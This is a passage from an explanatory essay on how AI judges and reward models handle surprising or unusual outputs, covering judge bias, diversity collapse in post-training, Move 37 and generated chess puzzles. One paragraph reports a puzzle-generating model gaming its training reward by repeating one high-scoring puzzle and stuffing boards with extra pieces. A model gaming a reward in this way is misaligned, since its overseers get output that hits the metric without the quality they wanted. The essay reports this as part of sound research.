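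Part of that difference may not be bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 comparisons, and some of the 278 votes against it were probably close calls that a fair judge could have decided either way. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, raises a similar objection to measures that compare the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers, since its own may be better. The paper uses other models' verdicts as a stand-in for true quality.

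A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, and it would then make the same mistake with another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* corrects for this and finds that only 51% of the examples in earlier work remain statistically significant. But these 51% account for about 90% of the self-preference originally measured, so the correction mostly removes examples that showed little self-preference.

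Wataoka and colleagues suspected that AI judges favour their own text because it is familiar to them. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and found that most of the judges they could test chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. The judges did this about equally whether or not they had written one of the answers. The researchers couldn't include GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference, in this analysis because they couldn't obtain its perplexity scores.

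Awuni and colleagues found a related bias in judges towards models from their own family. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a lift of 7.6 percentage points. All four families had a lift, averaging 6.7 points. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was 16 points higher than its support for other families, but more than half of that gap reflects the strength of Qwen's answers rather than bias.

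Judges gave each token of text from their own model family about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this familiarity to their statistical model, the coefficient for being in the same family fell by 61%. That fits Wataoka and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it, because a judge may find good text easier to predict.

Labelling a passage as human-written can make AI judges prefer it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions and varied the author labels. The "human" label shifted the preferences of 13 AI models by 34.3 percentage points and those of 556 people by 13.7. An AI judge could therefore favour AI prose when it is unlabelled but mark it down when it is labelled as AI.

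### The same models as writers and judges

Post-training narrows what models write, and it might also teach them to favour narrow writing when they judge. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The study used each family's base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation, plus an OLMo-2 version after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Every version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

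The models' stories became more predictable with training. Nik Khah and Bahreini used the other family's base model to measure each story's average surprisal per token in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Zephyr's average fell from 2.105 nats to 1.581 after fine-tuning, equivalent to a drop in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9. Across the trained stages, surprisal was 24% to 25% lower than for the base model's stories in Zephyr and 7% to 9% lower in OLMo-2.

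Before measuring the judges' preferences, the researchers tested each judge's basic competence by having it compare 60 stories with copies whose words were in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story at least 80% of the time, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above 50%.

| Judge | Chose the intact story as "more creative" | Chose it as "better" |
|---|---|---|
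| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, preference optimisation | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, preference optimisation | 40% | 98% |

Every trained judge failed when asked which story was more creative. Most tended to answer "A" whichever order the stories came in, but the fine-tuned Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text was good. Putting the question in the models' usual chat format made no difference, but asking which story was "better" did.

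For the main test, each judge compared 200 pairs of intact stories. The researchers then fitted this equation:

P(judge picks x) = a + b × (surprisal of x − surprisal of y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. When the judge was asked which story was "better", b for OLMo-2 went from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 in the final one. The stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats, so the judge's preference for the predictable story rose from about 2.3 percentage points to 2.8. Zephyr's b rose from 0.024 to 0.076, a shift towards the less predictable story. No trained judge's estimated preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one percentage point.

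Ten prompts are too few to rule out a small change. To estimate how large an increase could be, the researchers resampled the prompts 5,000 times, repeated the calculation for the base and trained judges each time, and took the increase that 95% of the results stayed below as an upper bound. This bound was at most 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. A large shift is therefore unlikely, but OLMo-2's small initial preference could have doubled without the study detecting it.

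Training strengthened other tendencies. When the question was which story was more "creative", longer stories won more often after training, and OLMo-2's average disagreement between the two display orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37. No judge reliably detected when a story answered a different prompt, even when the question was which story was "better", which is a serious weakness if value includes following the prompt.

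The main test also has a confounder, because each pair contained stories from two different stages of training. The later stories were more predictable, so a judge that liked them for another reason would have seemed to prefer predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to fix this by using a single Zephyr model to make pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality.

Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make the stories less predictable. Raising the temperature to 1.3 did, but one of those stories contradicted itself about whether a river was on the map. The two researchers read a sample of four pairs blind and preferred the ordinary story in each. They also tried selecting the less predictable of the ordinary stories, but two of the four they read scored 1 and 2 out of 5 for coherence. They never ran the judges on these pairs, because a judge that rejected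 the less predictable stories might only have been rejecting incoherent ones.

### When the typical picture is the wrong one

Pictures make it easier to separate familiarity from quality, because a prompt can specify details that anyone can check. One prompt in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) calls for an animal beside a pond, with just one small branch behind it. One image shows a cockroach and gets the branch right, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. The researchers call it prototypicality bias when a metric scores the cat image at least as high as the cockroach image.

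People chose the correct image in 82% to 91% of such pairs, depending on the subject. CLIPScore, which compares embeddings of the image and the prompt, chose it in 25% to 32%, and PickScore, a metric trained on human preferences, in 31% to 34%. Both did worse than guessing, so they must have tended to favour the typical image. They may have failed to detect the branch and scored only how typical the animal looked, but they would still tend to mark down an unusual picture that was correct.

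GPT-5 scored 51% to 56%. This is weaker evidence of a preference for typical images because a tie counts as a failure, and GPT-5 may have given many pairs equal scores. Roy and colleagues also trained their own metric, ProtoScore, on similar pairs, and it chose the correct image 91% to 98% of the time. So the bias can be reduced, at least on the kind of pair the metric was trained on.

### Reconciling the results

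The studies of text conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Tutone and colleagues and Wataoka and colleagues measured what judges prefer, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much that preference changes during post-training. A judge could learn to favour predictable text in pretraining and keep roughly the same preference afterwards. OLMo-2 may be an example, since its base model had a small but statistically significant preference for predictable stories. A 70-billion-parameter judge that scores polished AI stories alongside Reddit posts may also behave differently from a 7-billion-parameter judge that chooses between two stories by small models.

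A better test would use pairs of stories that readers rate as equally good but that differ in predictability. Professional writers could write a conventional and an unconventional version of each story, of about the same length. Base and trained judges of several sizes would then read each pair in both orders. If they still chose the conventional version more often than people did, polish would no longer be a likely explanation. Adding AI stories of equal quality would show whether judges also favour AI text for some other reason.

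Until someone runs that test, researchers can check their own judges fairly easily by adding some scrambled stories and some that answer the wrong prompt, then rejecting any judge that can't spot them. Asking about novelty and value separately matters even more with AI judges than with human ones, since a model may treat "creative" as meaning only "unusual". If most texts get the top score, comparing them in pairs will be more informative, provided that researchers present each pair in both orders and report how often the winner changes.

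The judges should come from different model families than the writers and, like a human panel, should work blind. Researchers also need human ratings for a sample of the texts, including some that are both unusual and good, because a random sample may contain very few of those. They can then check whether, among texts that people rated equally, the judge gives higher scores to the longer or more predictable ones.

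## What happens to unusual outputs when ratings become a training reward?

Developers also use ratings to train models, making highly rated answers more likely. A slight preference for familiar answers does little harm when someone compares two finished stories, but it can do much more in training because it changes the probability of every answer the model might give.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

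Training of this kind starts from a reference model, which gives each possible answer y a probability p(y). A reward r(y) scores each answer. The new model, q, should earn a high average reward without moving too far from the reference, so training maximises

average reward under q − b × KL(q ‖ p)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity as in Bayesian surprise. Here it measures how far the probabilities have moved, and b sets the penalty for moving them. Both terms fit into a single sum over answers:

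Σ q(y) × [r(y) − b × log(q(y) ÷ p(y))]

At the best q, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this total. That is only true if the expression in square brackets has the same value for every answer. Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ b) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives a river metaphor a probability of 0.8 and an equally good pickpocket metaphor 0.2. If the reward is unbiased, both metaphors receive the same reward, so the exponential term cancels out and the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

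Now suppose raters add a bonus for familiarity, so that r(y) = v(y) + a × log p(y), where v(y) is the answer's real value. The exponential of (a ÷ b) × log p(y) is p(y) raised to the power a/b, which gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(v(y) ÷ b)

If a is twice b, the exponent is 3. The cubes of 0.8 and 0.2 are 0.512 and 0.008. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give the river a share of about 0.985 and the pickpocket about 0.015. The pickpocket used to turn up once in five answers and now turns up once in 65, although nobody thinks it is worse. To keep its old share, its real value would have to exceed the river's by 2.8 times b.

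With equal values, an exponent of 3 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of one third. But raising the temperature afterwards doesn't cleanly reverse this, because samplers work on one token at a time and a higher temperature also makes "gravel" more likely.

A model can narrow even if raters have no taste for familiarity. Reward models, which learn to predict ratings, commonly assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

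P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If 60% of raters prefer the river, the difference is about 0.41. A model that starts with equal probabilities then produces the river 60% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, which matches the raters, and 98% of the time with a weight of 0.1. At the lower weight, the 40% of raters who preferred the pickpocket would hardly ever see it.

Such disagreement is common. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, and people often differed about which answers were good. Reward models matched the average human rating less well when the answers were similar in quality. Some of that drop is statistical, since correlations usually fall when the items differ less. But a reward model that gives two equally good answers slightly different scores will still make the higher-scoring one much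 more common if b is small.

### How strong is the preference for familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call raters' preference for familiar text a typicality bias. They estimated it from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating.

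Raters modestly preferred more typical answers, by a margin well outside the range of chance. The estimated effect of typicality, a, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

Of two correct answers, though, the more probable one may also be clearer or better organised, and a rater who prefers it for that reason isn't biased. The estimate therefore probably reflects some real differences in quality as well as bias. We can also infer little from it about poems or jokes, for which "correct" has no obvious meaning.

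*Verbalized Sampling* reports a second check, across five base models and four preference datasets, in which the preferred answer was also the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This check has the same problem in a stronger form. It didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets.

The 0.57 estimate also has to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer before it goes into the exponent, because it comes from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. With b at 0.1, the exponent for a 200-token answer is then only about 1.03, whereas substituting 0.57 directly would give 6.7.

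That can still matter, because long answers also differ much more in total probability than short ones. Suppose a model writes conventional stories half the time and unconventional ones the other half, and the two kinds differ by 0.4 nats per token, the average gap between the stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's pairs. With a at 0.57 and b at 0.1, the conventional share rises from 50% to about 91%, whatever the stories' length. With b at 1, it rises only to 56%. The measured bias could therefore cause serious narrowing, but this depends heavily on the penalty.

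### Where post-training loses variety

The derivation covers only the part of post-training that uses a reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied where in post-training models become less varied. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage. For each prompt across 15 tasks, they collected 16 answers and measured the average distance in meaning between them.

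Olmo 3 includes several lines of models trained from one base model. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models skip the first two stages.

| Share of the base model's variety left | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
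|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Stage skipped | Stage skipped | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss came in fine-tuning, before preferences were used, so raters' typicality bias can't have directly caused that part of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues suspect the training data was the cause, since it consisted of about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models. The Zephyr stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study also became much more predictable during fine-tuning.

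In the Instruct line, preference optimisation removed 23 percentage points, closer to what the derivation predicts. But some of the preference pairs came from GPT models' judgments, so this isn't a test of human taste either. The 62% figure is also hard to interpret, because Instruct began from the Think line's fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning on data from more sources restored part of the variety that the Think line had already lost.

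Some of the lost variety was not worth having. A model that makes ten different mistakes in a program is more varied than one that gets it right every time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. About 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems, and 83% on a set of instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format. So most of the loss on the programming problems came from removing errors.

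Post-training did narrow the content of stories. On creative-writing prompts, the base model's 16 answers had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones. After either full course of post-training, the figure was about 2.6. Although the Think model's ideas became less varied, its wording became much more varied over the same training, and its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. This may be why Padmakumar and colleagues found that post-training raised originality, since they counted unseen word sequences and took one answer per prompt.

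Imitating examples doesn't have to make a model narrower. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people say "river" 80% of the time and "pickpocket" 20%, that probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that gives those answers 98.5% and 1.5% of the time scores 0.97, which is 1.43 times the human figure, so it is too narrow. A model that gives each answer half the time scores 0.5, which is 0.74 times the human figure, so it is too varied.

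Researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started near 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning initially made it worse, raising its ratio on one survey to 2.22. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. The researchers also tested the models on programming problems, measuring how similar two programs were in structure. Two models started with too little variety and two with too much, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

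Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can differ from human variety. The gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap can't exceed 0.1.

This fits the Olmo results better than it first seems to. A model that imitates its examples closely ends up about as varied as they are, and examples that come from two models may not be varied at all. The proof also doesn't protect a model from a biased reward. If the reward cubes the probabilities, more ratings will only bring the model closer to the cubed probabilities. The experiments used surveys and code, so they don't show how much human writing would restore variety in stories.

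### The Artificial Hivemind and its reanalysis

Karouzos and colleagues compared models with their own base model, while *Artificial Hivemind* compares finished models' answers, both within one model and across models. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

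Some models gave strikingly similar answers. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself," though they come from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" to describe a phone case, but the prompt had asked for "bold designs".

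The best-known example is the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models in two dimensions and described two main groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues instead found one dominant idea and many rarer ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and they counted 34 other comparisons, including a pickpocket. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

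But much of that long tail comes from answers that list several metaphors. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 never appeared in an answer that settled on one. Among the 617 answers that did, 85.1% used the river, and the metaphors were less varied than an even split between two would be. Someone who asks for a metaphor usually wants only one, so for that person the corrected result is worse than an even split.

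Choosing time as the topic also made sameness easier to show. Of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, travel and the Internet, time had the most similar answers within each model.

Their objection to the 0.8 threshold, which many pairs with different ideas also pass, applies beyond this topic. Another measure in the original study also lacks a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each prompt and found that they came from about eight different models on average. That number would be 1 if each model had its own distinct ideas and about 22 if all the answers were thoroughly mixed, but nobody knows what it would be for 25 varied writers.

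Models return to the same few ideas on some prompts, and different models often choose the same ones. The shared prompt explains only part of this similarity. Neither study establishes that models are narrower than people, because neither has a usable set of human answers. The studies also don't show that post-training caused the similarity, since both tested finished models. Evidence for that has to come from work like Karouzos and colleagues'.

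### Better stories that resemble each other

Sameness across outputs is hard to notice within a single conversation. In their 2024 study, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser found that readers rated stories more highly when the writers had help from AI, but those stories were also more alike. Skobelev and colleagues cite similar results for essays written with InstructGPT, an early assistant model, and for ideas developed with ChatGPT.

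The two findings are compatible because one is about individual stories and the other is about how much the stories differ. Suppose ten writers working alone produce ten different plots with an average rating of 5. With help from a model, their average rises to 6, but six of them write the same plot. Each reader sees one story and is right to prefer it to what the writer would have done alone, but an editor who receives all ten stories gets five different plots instead of ten.

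Individual writers have little reason to give up the help, since they get the extra point and the harm is mostly to the collection. Ratings of single answers can't measure that harm, so if a developer collects only those ratings, a reward that leads to six lighthouse keepers can look like a plain improvement.

The models in these early experiments are several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed. The effect is still possible, though, because it depends on rating stories one at a time.

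### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied by embedding measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be sorted by idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and they didn't test the answers' quality.

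*Verbalized Sampling* is named after a different prompt that asks for several answers and the probability of each, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The reasoning is that a narrowed model still gives its most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list. In principle, the stated probabilities could match the base model's. The mathematical argument assumes that the model can report these probabilities accurately, so it shows only that such a list is possible.

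The experiments covered poems, stories and jokes written by models from 2024 and 2025. In the table, variety is 100 times the average distance in meaning between answers, and quality is a score out of 100 given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Variety / quality | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 / 61.9 | 18.3 / 61.2 | 21.9 / 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.2 / 59.3 | 29.6 / 56.9 | 34.7 / 56.5 |
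| Jokes | 30.0 / 84.0 | 58.8 / 82.8 | 62.5 / 82.8 |

For stories, variety rose by more than half and quality fell by 2.8 points. For poems and jokes, quality fell by about a point. The drops differed widely between models. GPT-4.1-mini's stories lost 6.7 points and GPT-4.1's lost 5.2, while the quality of stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 hardly changed. Someone who reads all five answers and keeps the best one may lose no quality.

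Asking for a plain list gives much of the gain in variety, about three-fifths for stories and nearly nine-tenths for jokes. Human ratings differed in one case, the variety of pairs of stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, the plain list scored 2.76, almost the same as single answers at 2.74, while the version with probabilities scored 3.06. So the probabilities may help with stories in a way that embeddings only partly measure.

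Asking for probabilities doesn't seem to help everywhere. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares this method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% for the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities, while Llama 8B's was 92.4% and 93.8%. I would try the plain request first, because it is simpler and how much the probabilities add depends on the task.

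The quality figures are less certain than the variety figures, because they come from an AI judge and the human study measured only variety. If the judge favors familiar text, as the raters do, it may have overstated the loss in quality.

### Changing what training rewards

A prompt has to counteract what the model learned, and users have to know about the prompt. The alternative is to change the training objective. For instance, *Creative Preference Optimization* rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, according to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

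In a simplified version, the developer subtracts c × log p(y) from the reward, which gives rarer answers a larger bonus. The exponent becomes 1 + (a − c)/b. With a at twice b, as before, setting c equal to a brings the exponent back to 1 and restores the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A larger c overcorrects. If c is three times b, the exponent is 0 and the two metaphors become equally common. If c is four times b, the exponent is −1 and the model produces the pickpocket metaphor four times as often as the other.

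That might be harmless with two good metaphors, but "gravel" gets the bonus too. At an exponent of −1, only a low value score keeps the model from writing nonsense, so the reward model must score value correctly every time. A developer who overestimates the raters' bias could therefore do more damage than the bias would.

Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, limits this risk by selecting answers that are both rare and high in quality. This is similar to filtering answers for quality and then ranking them by novelty, except that the selected answers become training examples. The quality threshold matters even more than in a benchmark, because the model learns to produce any nonsense that passes the filter.

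The Olmo models give a rough idea of how much quality can be lost when training is changed to keep outputs varied. On creative-writing prompts, the RL-Zero models kept about 100% of the base model's variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so it rated them no better overall. The Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the variety and won more than 97% of their comparisons.

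This is a large sacrifice, but a novelty bonus wouldn't necessarily require one as large. RL-Zero had no reward for good stories, so nothing in its training would have improved them. The comparison also used a low sampling temperature, 0.6, for every model, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. At 1.0, the base model would probably have been more varied and perhaps less coherent.

Any objective that rewards novelty also depends on the judge that scores it. Nik Khah and Bahreini's fine-tuned Zephyr judge usually rated scrambled stories as more creative than intact ones, so a developer who used it to reward creativity would be training a model to scramble its sentences.

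## How is a surprising answer recognised as good in games, code, mathematics and science?

Software can check some surprising answers without relying on a reader's judgement. A chess engine can check whether a strange sacrifice wins, a computer can run a strange program, and a proof assistant can check a strange proof line by line. The proof assistant would reject a scrambled proof at the first invalid line, whereas scrambled stories fooled the fine-tuned Zephyr judge.

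When a machine can check an answer's value, novelty is the harder part of creativity to establish. A proof can be checked on its own, but calling it new means claiming that nobody has published it in any language or notation, and no search covers everything. The checks also leave out some of what people care about, since a correct and new proof may not interest anyone.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles at the board game Go, played five games in Seoul against DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally against a lone white stone. Players usually make this move, called a shoulder hit, one line lower, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take a lot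 of secure territory along the side.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a program with two neural networks, a policy network that picked moves to consider and a value network that predicted who would win. AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of expert games, so it could estimate how likely a human was to play a given move. For move 37 the estimate was 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of about 13.3 bits. AlphaGo played the move anyway because, after searching further ahead, it rated the move above the usual ones.

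One of the English-language commentators called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Neither could say whether it was good. Lee left the room, then took nearly 15 minutes to reply after he returned. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier and had since advised its developers. He also found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones AlphaGo had already played, and he called it beautiful.

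The famous 1-in-10,000 figure for move 37 is less remarkable than it sounds. About 325 points on the board were still empty. If a human would choose one of the ten most natural moves 99% of the time, the other 315 would have an average probability of about 1 in 31,500, and nearly all of them would be bad. The figure is also an estimate from a model of human play, not a count from real games. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui as saying that no experienced human would ever have played move 37, which goes further than the estimate. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated probability and helped him win his only game of the match.

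AlphaGo's win in the second game is only weak evidence that move 37 was good, though people often treat it as proof. AlphaGo won four of the five games, so it would probably have won this one with an ordinary move too. If, for example, it wins 85% of the time when move 37 is good and 70% of the time when the move is a mistake, someone who starts out undecided should be only about 55% confident in the move after seeing the win.

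Lee's opinion counts for more. He had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but said this move convinced him it was creative. However, a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37* objects that even a random move can have a psychological effect if it is surprising enough. Surprise alone would explain Lee's long pause as well as the move's brilliance would.

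The same contributor suggests checking the game with KataGo, a later and freely available Go program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) did this and found that KataGo would first have exchanged a pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo learned by methods similar to those of AlphaGo's successors, so the two programs may share some mistakes. Still, the move could have failed this check, and a random move almost certainly would have. The check also revealed a small fault in AlphaGo's timing that none of the commentators could have noticed during the game.

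### Chess puzzles that a weak player would miss

AlphaGo estimated what a human would play separately from who would win. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built a similar separation into a training reward. They wanted a model to invent positions in which the winning move looks wrong. They trained several models on puzzles from Lichess, a free chess site, then trained one of them further by reinforcement learning.

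A position had to pass two checks. Its solution had to be unique, meaning that the best move had to be much better than the second best. The chess engine Stockfish scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a formula turns that into a winning chance w between −1 and 1:

w = 2 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns)) − 1

The values of the two moves must differ by at least 0.5. If the best move leaves White three pawns ahead and the next best leaves the game level, their values are 0.502 and 0, so the position just passes. If the best move leaves White nine pawns ahead and the next best leaves White five ahead, the difference is only 0.20 and the position fails, because White wins easily either way.

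The solution also had to be counter-intuitive. Feng and colleagues treated a shallow engine search as a stand-in for intuition and a deep one as a stand-in for the truth. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, give the resulting score as a single formula:

score = 0.8 × (depth ÷ 50) − 0.1 × (value of captured piece ÷ 9)

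Depth is how far ahead Stockfish must search before it first finds the best move, up to 50. Capturing a piece lowers the score, with the piece counting from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen, because even a beginner looks at a move that takes the queen. A position passes if it scores above 0.1. At depth 10, a quiet move scores 0.16 and passes, but a queen capture scores 0.06 and fails. The quiet move needs a depth of at least 7 to pass, while the queen capture needs at least 13.

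Feng and colleagues chose these weights using a small set of positions they had labelled by hand as counter-intuitive or not. On 41 test positions, 21 of them counter-intuitive, the chosen formula had an average precision of 0.74. Average precision is 1 when all the counter-intuitive positions rank above all the others, and a random ranking would get a little over 0.5. The formula therefore captures only part of what people mean by counter-intuitive. The researchers also used the test positions to choose between versions of the formula, so 0.74 may be slightly too high.

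Reinforcement learning raised the share of generated positions that passed both tests from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles. When trained only to maximise the reward, the model kept producing one high-scoring puzzle over and over. It also filled boards with extra queens and knights, and some positions were hard for the engine only because the defender could give a string of pointless checks. The researchers limited the number of pieces, penalised the model for moving too far from its Lichess training, and gave the full reward only to puzzles that differed enough from earlier ones. Puzzles therefore had to meet a quality standard and then a novelty requirement, with an engine rather than a reader judging quality.

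Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale of 0 to 3. The researchers selected the AI puzzles for the booklet in the table with help from experienced players, who looked through the top 50 for each theme.

| Source of puzzles | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.74 |
| Booklet | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
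| AI, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.28 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

According to the paper's abstract, experts found the AI puzzles more creative than those from books. That holds only for the AI puzzles in the booklet, and their lead of 0.09 is much smaller than the standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39. The automatically selected puzzles better show what the system can do by itself. They ranked between the book puzzles and the Lichess ones, which is still a good result for a model that had never seen a composed puzzle. The players also rated these automatically selected puzzles the least realistic of the four groups.

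### What the chess experts said

The researchers also sent the booklet to Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess compositions, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, all of whom have written about beauty in chess. Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* that the three rarely agreed on which puzzles were best, though there was one puzzle they all admired.

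In that puzzle, White has two active rooks near Black's king and a queen far away on the side of the board. White wins by moving one rook so that Black can capture either rook. After Black takes one, White slides the queen back to the corner instead of attacking at once. Black takes the second rook, and the queen then comes up the long diagonal with an attack that Black can't stop. Avni said the opening sacrifice was not a move one would consider first. Levitt praised the long queen move, which is harder to see than a normal one.

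Their overall verdict was more mixed, as they found some positions trivial or unrealistic and the collection as a whole less profound than traditional endgame studies. Levitt wrote that the endgame compositions were "not yet at a prize-winning level" but thought they showed the potential. Sadler dislikes positions in which one side's pieces are clearly misplaced. This preference limits how far a composer can go to create surprise.

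So the engine could check whether each solution worked, but the experts still disagreed about which puzzles were worth solving. Their judgement was also a better guide to novelty than the automatic metrics. Feng and colleagues measured how many pieces would have to change to turn a generated position into its nearest neighbour on Lichess. For the unique positions from one of their models, MaskGIT, the average was about 11, close to the 12 that separate one Lichess puzzle from the next. But people have composed chess problems since the ninth century, and most of those aren't on Lichess. Sadler, who knows a lot of chess but not every problem, said he didn't think he had ever seen one puzzle's combination of a pawn promoting to a knight and a smothered mate (in which the king's own pieces block its escape).

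The follow-up by Selkee and colleagues suggests that making such a system more controllable can make counter-intuitive puzzles rarer. Their model lets a user choose the themes of a puzzle, such as "rook endgame". Before reinforcement learning, 22% of its positions had a unique solution and the requested themes. One training run raised that share to 42%, but the share of all positions that had a unique solution and were counter-intuitive fell from 0.41% to 0.23%. Another run raised the second share to 0.85% but lowered the first to 16%. Two runs are too few to show that this trade-off is unavoidable.

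### Novel programs that don't win

Machine-learning competitions offer another objective check, because every entry gets a score on hidden data. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI agents on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. The agents used GPT-5 or the smaller open model Qwen3-32B. Each run lasted up to eight hours and ten episodes. An episode begins with a new plan and ends when the agent's code produces a valid score.

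The researchers measured Boden's two kinds of novelty separately. For P-creativity, three student annotators compared each of 300 episodes with the earlier ones in the same run and placed it on this scale:

- 0, routine: repeats an earlier approach with little change, such as a new learning rate
- 1, combinational: puts existing parts together in a new way
- 2, exploratory: adds something new within the same framework, such as going from one model to a cross-validated group of models
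- 3, hybrid: does both
- 4, transformational: changes how the agent represents the problem or what it searches for

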